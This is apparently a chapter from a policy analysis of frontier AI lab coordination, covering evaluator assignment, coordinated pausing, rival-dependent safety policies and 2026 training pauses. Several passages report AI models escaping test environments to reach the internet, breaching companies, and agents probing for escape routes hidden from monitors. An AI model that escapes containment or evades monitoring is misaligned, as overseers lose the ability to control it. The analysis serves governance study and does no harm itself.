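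The two companies remained competitors throughout. In early August 2025, *WIRED* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. The companies called their exercise a pilot, and it is unclear whether they have repeated it. In their statements about the 2026 test incidents, both call for more cooperation between laboratories, but neither mentions a second exchange. Without a regular schedule, threatening to refuse the next round has little effect.

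The Frontier Model Forum gives some developers a standing channel for sharing information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the industry body in 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities in AI systems, threats such as attempts at unauthorised access, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A contractor's faulty test environment fits these categories only loosely. In July 2026 the warning reached OpenAI through Irregular, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions the Forum in its account. Irregular concluded that the industry needs clearer mechanisms for sharing such information.

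Passing on a warning of this kind should be one of the easier forms of cooperation. The work of finding the problem is already done, and a developer that keeps quiet risks a rival having an accident that damages trust in both companies' models. Members may be more reluctant to share what they know about a new capability, since that could help a competitor build it.

### Choosing the assessor

When developers choose and pay their own assessors, they can choose the most lenient, a practice known as evaluator shopping. Suppose three evaluators would wrongly pass an unsafe model with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 40%. A developer that wants a pass would choose the third, giving an unsafe model a 40% chance of passing. If someone else assigned the evaluator at random, the chance would be about 23%. A developer that could try all three and publish only a favourable result would get a wrongful pass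 about 57% of the time, if the evaluators' mistakes were independent.

If developers choose lenient assessors, strict ones lose customers and have a reason to relax. This can happen without dishonesty, since a developer may prefer an assessor that is quick and asks for little access. Each developer would like a lenient assessor for itself and strict ones for its rivals, whose accidents would hurt it too. They might therefore all accept a common rule requiring stricter assessors than any would choose alone.

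Anthropic proposed such a rule in June 2026, in a framework for regulation aimed mainly at the US federal government. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* sets out the terms. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Within six months, each would have to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to it. To keep developers from shopping for lenient evaluators, Anthropic wants a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers.

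Ratings expose lenient evaluators, but a developer that is free to choose could still pick one with a poor rating. Assigning evaluators removes that choice, and an evaluator has less to fear from reporting bad news when its next job doesn't depend on pleasing the developer. Ratings also need data, and real disasters are too rare to supply much. A regulator could instead plant known faults in test models and count how many each evaluator finds. With 20 planted faults, a good evaluator might find 16 and a weaker one 12, but chance would typically move either figure by about two, so the regulator would need many more faults to rank evaluators reliably.

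Assigning auditors to companies has worked in another industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings repeated. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants they audited later polluted less. Because the trial changed several things at once, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. Pollution is also far easier to measure than the safety of an AI model.

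A useful rating would also have to cover how securely an evaluator runs its tests and how promptly it reports its own failures, because financial independence and strictness would not have fixed Irregular's internet connections. AISI gave the number of incidents, named the models and committed to an independent review, so it would presumably score better on reporting than Irregular.

Whoever assigns evaluators also decides how many developers depend on each one. Suppose there are five developers, and each evaluator's environment has an independent 30% chance of a fault. If one evaluator tests all five developers, there is a 30% chance that a fault affects all of them. If each developer has a separate evaluator, the chance that all five are affected falls to 0.2%, but the chance that at least one is affected rises to 83%. Separate evaluators are better if the main worry is that every developer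 will be misled at once, while a single, thoroughly checked environment is better if any one incident could destroy public trust. A single environment would also take less work to check. The choice of evaluator would matter even more if several developers had agreed to pause whenever one model failed a test, because a lenient evaluator could then keep all of them from pausing.

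## A proposal to pause together when one model fails a test

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, describes how a failed test at one frontier developer could halt risky work at all of them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers it the most developed pause proposal. Earlier in 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, had published an open letter asking every laboratory to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but as Felstead notes, no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. Alaga and Schuett's pause would begin only when a model showed a dangerous capability. Developers would be agreeing in advance to a pause that might never happen, which is probably easier than agreeing to stop at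 once.

### The five steps

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any that are already on the market, and publishes no related research.
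3. The other developers hear of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls, such as limits on who may use it.
5. Work resumes when the models reach a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting this above the danger threshold, so that a model must pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed.

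The proposal does not specify how dangerous a capability has to be, how safe is safe enough, or which models count as similar. Its second step would also prevent members from publishing the weights of a frontier model (the numbers that make it work), because nobody can restrict access to a model that others have already downloaded.

### Four versions

| Version | Who tests | How rivals find out | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
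|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or third parties | Published results | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers apply pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | Outside auditor | The developer tells them | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor tells them | The auditor | The auditor |
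| Legal duty | Outside auditor | The regulator tells them | The regulator, with fines | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing requires the least of developers. The public would expect them to publish test results before releasing a model, so that outside researchers could object. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But money and prestige may count for more with developers than public pressure, and Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other versions of the proposal.

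Under a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract with one another and let an independent arbitrator settle disputes. Alternatively, the Frontier Model Forum could make pausing a condition of membership. Under the mutual auditor version, each developer gives the same auditor access to all its frontier models, permission to warn its rivals, and the power to decide when work resumes. Alaga and Schuett think this version comes close to the best balance between usefulness and feasibility. Competition law is an obstacle, especially for a contract made directly between rivals.

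They eventually want a legal duty, because they think democratic institutions should be involved in decisions about public safety. But legislation is slow, companies may lobby to weaken it, and regulators may be reluctant to enforce it.

### Incentives to test weakly or hide a failure

A developer that wants to avoid a pause can test its model half-heartedly or train it on tasks like those in the test. Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping test questions private and using long tests that involve people at several stages, since these are harder to train for.

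False alarms also matter more in a joint scheme. Suppose five developers each test two models a year, and each test has an independent 5% chance of failing a harmless model. A developer that pauses only for its own failures has about a 10% chance of a needless pause each year. If all five pause whenever any model fails, the chance is 40%. The same rule makes real dangers harder to miss. If five similar models share a dangerous capability and each test has a 60% chance of finding it, there is a 99% chance that at least one test will. Developers will want a high danger threshold to avoid needless pauses, but a higher threshold makes each test more likely to miss a real danger.

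A developer whose model fails the test has to decide whether to report the failure. Suppose reporting would cost it 10 in delayed sales and lost customers. Concealment is more profitable unless the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty exceeds 10. At a 20% chance of discovery the penalty must be above 50, and at an 80% chance it must be above 12.5. If discovery also forces the developer to pause, these thresholds fall to 40 and 2.5. A whistleblower programme, or an auditor with the right to read documents and interview staff, can therefore replace a large fine by making discovery more likely. Open refusal to pause is easier to deter than concealment, since everyone sees it and any penalty above 10 is enough. Alaga and Schuett worry that a developer might pay the penalty and carry on, and they suggest tying penalties to revenue.

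Pausing together reduces what a developer loses by reporting that its model failed a test. Suppose 7 of the 10 it would lose is business that would go to rivals who kept working. If they pause too, it loses only 3, and at a 20% chance of discovery, a penalty above 15 for hiding the failure is enough to make reporting the better choice.

But a joint pause also gives rivals a reason to keep quiet about a failed test. If only the failing developer had to stop, its rivals would gain by exposing it. Under a joint pause they would have to stop too, so a rival that heard of a hidden failure might not report it. If that cut the chance of discovery from 20% to 5%, the penalty would have to exceed 60. This is a serious weakness because the pausing agreement relies on developers to police one another.

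A mutual auditor avoids much of the problem because it runs the tests itself and has no models of its own to pause. Developers could still hide a model from the auditor or release one it hadn't tested. Alaga and Schuett point out that OpenAI released a different version of GPT-4 from the one its outside evaluators had examined.

If a developer reported a failure that nobody else could have discovered, that would be unusually good evidence that it was reasoning from the developers' joint interest, although it might have reported the failure only because it was afraid of its own model.

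### Which models are similar?

Once one developer reports a failure, its rivals have a reason to argue that their own models are different. The developer that failed would rather not pause alone, so it has a reason to argue that the models are alike.

A dispute in June 2026 shows how such an argument might go. The US government applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone for more than two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software vulnerabilities the researchers had got Fable 5 to find. The researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one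 of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

Anthropic offered this as evidence that the method had exposed nothing uniquely dangerous. In a coordinated pause, the same results could have been an argument for OpenAI to stop too. Comparing what models can do seems a better way to judge their similarity than comparing their size or design, and each developer could run its own models through the test that the first model failed. But developers would have the same incentive as before to test weakly, unless an auditor ran the tests.

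Anthropic is also drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious such bypasses are. One of the scale's four criteria is how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. A scale like this would help developers agree on a danger threshold. But a capability would score lower once several models had it, so developers that raced to the same capability could weaken the case for a pause.

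### Who gains, and for how long?

Suppose a leader is three months ahead of a follower and nine months ahead of a third developer outside the scheme, and that all three normally progress at the same speed. If the leader and the follower both stop completely, the gap between them stays the same, but the outsider gains on both. After six months it has caught the follower and is three months behind the leader. A follower that cares most about staying ahead of the outsider will therefore refuse a pause of more than six months, while the leader could accept one of almost nine.

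The disagreement reverses if the pause covers only models as capable as the leader's. The follower can then keep working until it reaches the same level, which takes three months. It wants the pause to last at least that long, while the leader wants it to end sooner. A leader that can keep selling its best model during the pause may still be content to wait, but one that has to withdraw it will want a short pause.

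The outsider does best, since it gains ground and also benefits from any reduction in the shared risk. These gaps are close to real ones. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

A developer might trigger a pause dishonestly, because a pause can benefit some developers at others' expense. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a leader could do this to delay its competitors, and that a laggard might do it to catch up if developers used different auditors. A company whose latest training run had gone badly would also lose little by stopping. Even an honest developer should expect suspicion. In October 2025, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused an Anthropic co-founder of using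 fear to win favourable regulation. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Anthropic's concern was sincere.

Developers may also disagree about when to resume. Those whose own models did not fail will probably want to return to work first, and a developer that starts a month before the others gains a month on them. If each expects the others to start early, the pause will collapse. Developers would still be tempted to start early even if an auditor or regulator made the decision instead of a vote. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms wait for safety to catch up only when the wait is short, which suggests that developers may not sustain a long pause. A high danger threshold would prevent needless pauses, but developers would be further into dangerous territory when a pause began and would have longer to wait.

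### Problems and replies

Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that there is no empirical evidence yet for the benefits of their scheme. They expect it to give researchers time to study real dangerous models, and to encourage developers to share safety methods, since a rival's failure would stop everyone. They also answer a long list of objections:

| Problem | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Chinese developers could catch up | Pauses would be short, US export controls limit China's access to chips, and Chinese companies have less incentive to build frontier models |
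| People might rely on pausing alone | Experts already agree that AI safety needs several kinds of measure |
| A leader might trigger a pause to hold back its rivals | Open testing and whistleblowers would make this risky |
| Capabilities could jump when a pause ends | The pause should slow capability research, and not only deployment |
| Repeated warnings could seem like false alarms | Warnings may be justified as preparation for the next generation of models |
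| A developer could release a different model from the one tested | Auditors could compare the two models' outputs, or computing providers could check that the weights match |
| Safety research can also improve capabilities | Developers could limit data and computing power during a pause |
| Developers may not agree on which tests to use | Some variety helps to catch different kinds of failure |
| Investors might object | If the leading developers all pause, investors have few better alternatives |
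| Auditors could leak trade secrets | Auditors could examine models in secure rooms |

The reply about China, that its companies have little interest in strong models, is now the hardest to defend. In July 2025, Silicon UK's *OpenAI Delays Open Source Model Indefinitely* reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had started a wave of competition and that Alibaba and Baidu had since adopted its open approach. The point about short pauses holds up better, since a six-week pause would use up about a sixth of a nine-month lead. But the scheme calls for a pause every time a model fails, and four such pauses would use up more than half the lead.

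Preventing a jump in capabilities may be harder than the reply suggests. Researchers can work on better training methods without training a large model, and an auditor would struggle to tell whether they had stopped.

### Has anyone paused for a rival's failure?

No public record shows a developer pausing in 2025 or 2026 because another company's model had failed a test. Developers held back models or stopped work several times, but the reasons they gave concerned their own models or standards. In early 2025, Anthropic took extra time to examine Claude 3.7 Sonnet because its safety team feared that the model could help people make biological weapons, according to Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI*. That July, OpenAI delayed the release of an open-weight model to run more safety tests.

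OpenAI's partial training pause in August 2026 resembled the first two steps of the scheme. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that OpenAI's unreleased model Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI kept many tasks on hold until it had moved them to stricter security. It announced its concern about Astra publicly, but no rival is known to have paused similar work in response. In September OpenAI paused training again and delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Scripps News' *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed* links both decisions to concerns about OpenAI's own systems.

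Anthropic came closest to pausing over a rival's failure in July 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure led it to review its own tests. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review, but only after finding signs that its models might have had internet access. It later paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, a pause that Nolan (2026), in Fortune, attributes to incidents involving Anthropic's own models.

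OpenAI's warning did influence Anthropic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that OpenAI's account of models escaping through an unknown software flaw showed the need to strengthen the test environments themselves. Anthropic searched for problems and paused testing because of what it found, without any agreement between the companies. If it had found nothing wrong, it would presumably have carried on. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a rival's failed test would have been reason enough to stop work on similar models.

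A company that slowed down partly because a rival had done so might not admit it publicly. But Anthropic was still calling for a mechanism for coordinated pacing on 31 August, so it seems unlikely that one was already operating in private.

A scheme based on tests might not have caught Anthropic's problem. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic said its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for such behaviour, including a faulty hacking exercise that a model cannot solve within the rules. Alaga and Schuett designed their scheme mainly around what models can do, although they say tests of how models behave could also trigger a pause. But a test could easily miss behaviour as rare as the breaches Anthropic found in its July review.

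## Company policies that depend on rivals, and pauses taken alone

Several frontier developers have published policies on when they would hold back their own models, though they have no agreement to stop work when a rival's model fails a test. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Each lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company plans to have ready when a model reaches them. The companies can rewrite these policies whenever they like, so the policies are much less binding than a contract. But competitors can still learn from them in advance what a company intends to do if others are less careful.

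### What the policies promise

The best-known promise in Anthropic's original 2023 policy made no exception for careless rivals. The policy's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

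Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates the safeguards the company expects to put in place whatever its competitors do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, it plans protections at least as strong as its current ones for future models that might help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon, but it recommends that every developer go further and make such models safe even from well-resourced attackers.

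An appendix sets out three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary.
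- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these covers a rival that is level with Anthropic and careless. In that case, Anthropic promises only what is on its own list, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

The first two commitments also concern future models. "Highly capable" means roughly that a model could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. In July Anthropic specified that the second test is not met if AI speeds up research but other factors keep the overall pace the same.

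The second commitment requires evidence about every competitor, which could be hard to get. Suppose there are four competitors, each with a 90% chance of having strong safeguards and, if it has them, an 80% chance of being able to prove it. The chance that all four can prove they have strong safeguards is about 27%.

Suppose two equally advanced developers have both adopted the appendix word for word, and neither can yet show that its model is safe. Neither has to wait, because neither has a significant lead or evidence that the other is safe. If both could show that their models were safe, both would have to keep to that standard. This is a stag hunt again, and the appendix doesn't get the two companies from the worse outcome to the better one. A promise to delay if the other developer also promised to delay would do more, because it would not require either to be safe already.

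Under a clause dating from April 2025, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective".

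Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new version among its posts from early October to early November, so the clause is probably still in force.

Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its framework, warning that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. It recommended these safeguards to the whole industry because they protect society only if all relevant developers use them.

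| Policy | If a rival is less careful | What the company still promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No duty to pause unless Anthropic has a significant lead | The safeguards on its own list, and regular public reports on risk |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may lower its requirements | A public announcement, and safeguards stronger than the rival's |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | It may not adopt some safeguards | No fixed minimum for those safeguards |

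### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on all developers, so a pause by only one could leave the world less safe. Developers "with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

Whether a lone pause raises the risk of disaster depends on how much of the paused company's work its rivals take over. Suppose a careful developer does 40% of frontier development and its rivals do the rest. The risk would be 5% if the careful developer did all the work and 15% if its rivals did, so the present risk is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 15% = 11%. If the careful developer stops, the risk rises to 15% if its rivals take over all of its work and falls to 9% if they take over none.

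The break-even point comes when rivals take over one third of the careful developer's work, which is the ratio of its risk to theirs. If a developer is only slightly safer than its rivals, with a risk of 13.5% against their 15%, a pause would make matters worse only if they took over more than 90% of its work. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest if Anthropic is much safer than its competitors. The calculation leaves out the safety research that a pause might interrupt, which would strengthen the argument, and any pressure that a pause might put on rivals to slow down, which would weaken it.

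*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a second reason for the change. Under the old policy, a model that crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research. It replaced the policy two weeks later. The timing fits the argument about incentives, but it also fits a less charitable reading, in which Anthropic loosened its rules just as they were about to constrain it.

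Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who takes "significant responsibility" for the change, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. He also concedes that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself, and that Anthropic was to blame for this impression. In the comments on the online forum LessWrong, a critic replied that the old policy had been presented as unconditional and called the move to a conditional one "massive".

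The critic's argument is stronger. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had wanted to keep training without adequate safeguards, it would have had to revise its promise publicly when doing so looked worst. The prospect of that embarrassment was the main reason rivals could believe the promise. The new policy lets Anthropic continue without revising anything. The company's board can still change the policy after consulting a trust that oversees the company, and Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

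Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause also drew criticism. Its conditions make it narrower than it first appears, but the third condition has a weakness. Suppose one developer's careless release creates a 20% risk of a severe attack, and each further developer that relaxes its safeguards adds one percentage point. Each could honestly conclude that its adjustment made little difference, yet five such adjustments would raise the risk to 25%.

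### When developers match the least careful rival

Suppose developers A, B and C would choose safety standards of 8, 7 and 3 if they ignored one another. Suppose also that none of them will go more than 2 points above its lowest rival, for fear of losing too much ground. C stays at 3, so A and B go no higher than 5. If C drops to 1, A and B drop to 3.

| Situation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each ignores the others | 8 | 7 | 3 |
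| Nobody goes more than 2 above its lowest rival | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| The same, but C drops to 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A keeps to 8 whatever happens | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| C promises to match its lowest rival | 8 | 7 | 7 |

A change of 2 points at the least careful company has lowered the total by 6, from 13 to 7. Yet A and B are no less concerned about safety than before, and each can truthfully say it is still the more careful company.

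The 2-point margin prevents a complete collapse. The developer with the lowest standard can always choose its preferred level, because the rule limits only the developers above it. If the developers instead refused to go above their lowest rival at all, any common standard from 0 to 3 could last. They might all stay at 1, for example, only because each expected the others to stay there. OpenAI's commitment to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to provides a similar margin.

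Mistakes about rivals would also lower standards. If A wrongly believed that C had dropped to 1, it would drop to 3. OpenAI's condition that it must first confirm the change helps protect against this, although companies see little of one another's internal safeguards.

The fourth row shows why a careful company may achieve little by setting an example. If A abandons the rule and stays at 8, B does not change its standard, because B is watching C. A's higher standard still reduces the danger from A's own models, but it doesn't make B safer.

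A promise by C, the least careful company, would do much more to raise standards across the industry. If C promised to match its lowest rival, it would rise from 3 to 5. A and B could then rise to 7, C would follow them, and A would return to its preferred 8. Anthropic's second commitment is an upward promise of this kind, but such a promise has no effect at a company that is already more careful than its rivals.

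The real policies leave more room for judgment than this. OpenAI says it "may" adjust its requirements, and Anthropic leaves itself free to do more than it has promised.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that competition can also push standards up, which he calls the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When a company develops and publishes a safer way of working, others can adopt it. Talented people prefer to work for the careful company, which gives its rivals a reason to copy it. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

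A simple game shows how this could work. Suppose a safety practice costs a company 4 a year, and a company with the practice attracts staff and customers worth 6 from a rival without it.

| | Rival adopts | Rival does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Company adopts | −4 | 2 |
| Company does not adopt | −6 | 0 |

Adopting the practice is the best response whatever the rival does, so both companies adopt it. Each then pays 4 and attracts nobody. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the selfish choice is the careful one. Both would earn more if they agreed to drop the practice, unless it reduced their shared risk by an amount worth more than 4 to each. Competition here protects the public from an agreement the companies might otherwise make.

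But the reward has to exceed the cost. If the practice cost 10, a company that adopted it alone would lose 4, and neither would adopt it. A long pause in training probably also costs more than the reward. Companies may therefore follow the most careful competitor on cheap safeguards and the least careful on expensive ones. Anthropic's third commitment follows much the same pattern, since it covers safeguards that cost about as much as the competitor's and does not require a delay.

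Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. He does not name the practices or the companies, or say how often interest led to adoption. He also runs Anthropic, which benefits from this account. Recruitment records and the dates when rivals adopted particular practices would be much better evidence.

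Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes the recruiting mechanism but doubts the signal it sends. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to cite its safety practices, so a rival may overestimate how much they matter to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good. In the game above, a rival that overestimated the reward would adopt more practices. But if an imitation that cost 1 satisfied recruits, the rival would have little reason to adopt a real practice that cost 4.

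Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race on capability as well as safety, because it builds more powerful models partly to influence how others build them. Amodei partly agrees. He writes that the leading company has more of this influence but that being ahead also accelerates the field, and adds in a footnote that a company that isn't leading can still have some influence. Mowshowitz takes that last point as a reason not to lead, since he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. If he is right about the standards, getting every company to copy them would do too little good to justify a faster race.

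Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. Both agree that voluntary action is not enough, and Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

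### The pauses of July to September 2026

The policies describe what companies might do, but in the summer of 2026 several of them actually held back.

| Developer | What prompted it | What stopped, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | The Hugging Face incident | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, restored in stages |
| Anthropic, from 23 July | Signs that its own models had reached the internet during tests | Cyber evaluations |
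| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face incident and early results on its model Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | The same two developments | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, until 28 August |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Its own tests of Astra | Work on Astra that did not meet a stricter security standard |
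| Anthropic, August | Incidents involving its own models | Some higher-risk training, for several weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model that gained limited internet access | Training and internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days |
| OpenAI, late September | Safety concerns about the model itself | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. OpenAI treated this form of training as risky because it often lets the model use tools. Meta also held back a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September.

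The August pauses were partial. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company's new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company said its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. It also moved safety research to the more secure systems first, so that this research could restart before other work.

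On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It also concluded that Astra had reached its highest level of cyber capability and that the safeguards were now strong enough to release it.

The work that stopped on 7 August is the clearest case of a written policy taking effect. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, but it might have reached the "Critical" threshold, so the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow its development until the right safeguards were ready. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. OpenAI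 slowed Astra without any sign that its competitors would do the same with their models.

Rivals kept releasing models during the pauses. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the next pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before that pause ended. These releases do not prove that the rivals had kept training at full speed, because they had probably finished most of the work on those models earlier. If they slowed training in August, the only visible sign might be a late release months afterward.

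### How the September pause ended

OpenAI used the September pause to test its defences by having teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The company repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

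The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October. The 22-day delay was twice as long as the pause itself. A rival that had stopped work in September and relied on OpenAI's public statements to decide when to resume would have lost three weeks. OpenAI had not promised anyone that it would announce the restart, so the delay was not a breach, but it shows how long a detection lag can be even for an openly declared pause.

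OpenAI also decided for itself when its systems were safe enough. METR and Redwood Research, which had reviewed its internal safeguards earlier in the year, reported new weaknesses on 22 October. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra was similarly limited. By early November, OpenAI's website listed GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest models and also listed a safety document for GPT-6.1 Terra, so the company had not held back the whole GPT-6.1 family.

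### Why did they pause?

These pauses show that a company will sometimes stop while its rivals continue. Anthropic paused work within months of dropping its promise to do so, which supports its claim that it can still hold back when its policy doesn't require it. But the pauses of known length lasted only days or weeks, and stopping everything for 11 days uses up about an eighth of a three-month lead. A pause long enough to lose the lead would be a harder test of whether a company will stop alone.

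A self-interested company would be expected to pause after its own accident or bad test result, because it would lose money and customers if there were another accident. The same is true of a company that fears lawsuits or cares about the developers' joint interest or the public.

Suppose a developer would lose 40 from another incident and outsiders would lose 60, and a pause would lower the probability of an incident from 15% to 5%. The pause would then reduce the developer's expected loss by 4 and everyone's combined expected loss by 10. A purely selfish developer would pause if it lost 3 by doing so, but only a developer that cares about outsiders would pause if it lost 7. An observer would need to know that the loss from pausing was between 4 and 10 to tell which kind of developer had paused.

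Full legal liability for the harm to outsiders would make the pause worth 10 to the developer as well, so a selfish company would then behave the same as one that counted everybody's losses as its own. The company's motive may hardly matter for public safety, but it does matter to rivals who want to know whether the company would keep an agreement that no court enforces.

OpenAI's statements can be read in more than one way. In August its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters that the company felt great urgency to raise standards and to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios. That suggests he expected rivals to continue. On 30 November OpenAI said that it had paused in September despite losing ground to competitors, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026).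 If so, the pause did hurt OpenAI, but the company gave that account while arguing for common rules that would keep careful companies from being at a disadvantage. A company that had decided to be careful would want such rules even if it were selfish.

There is also evidence of legal pressure. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The suit came too late to cause the summer pauses, but in July OpenAI's lawyers could have foreseen a suit like it.

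Internal records from before each pause would be the most useful evidence of motive. If managers compared the cost of delay with the likely fines and lost sales, that would suggest self-interest or legal exposure. If they continued a pause after their lawyers and security staff had said the company no longer needed it for its own protection, concern for others would become more plausible. The California lawsuit may force disclosure of some of these records.

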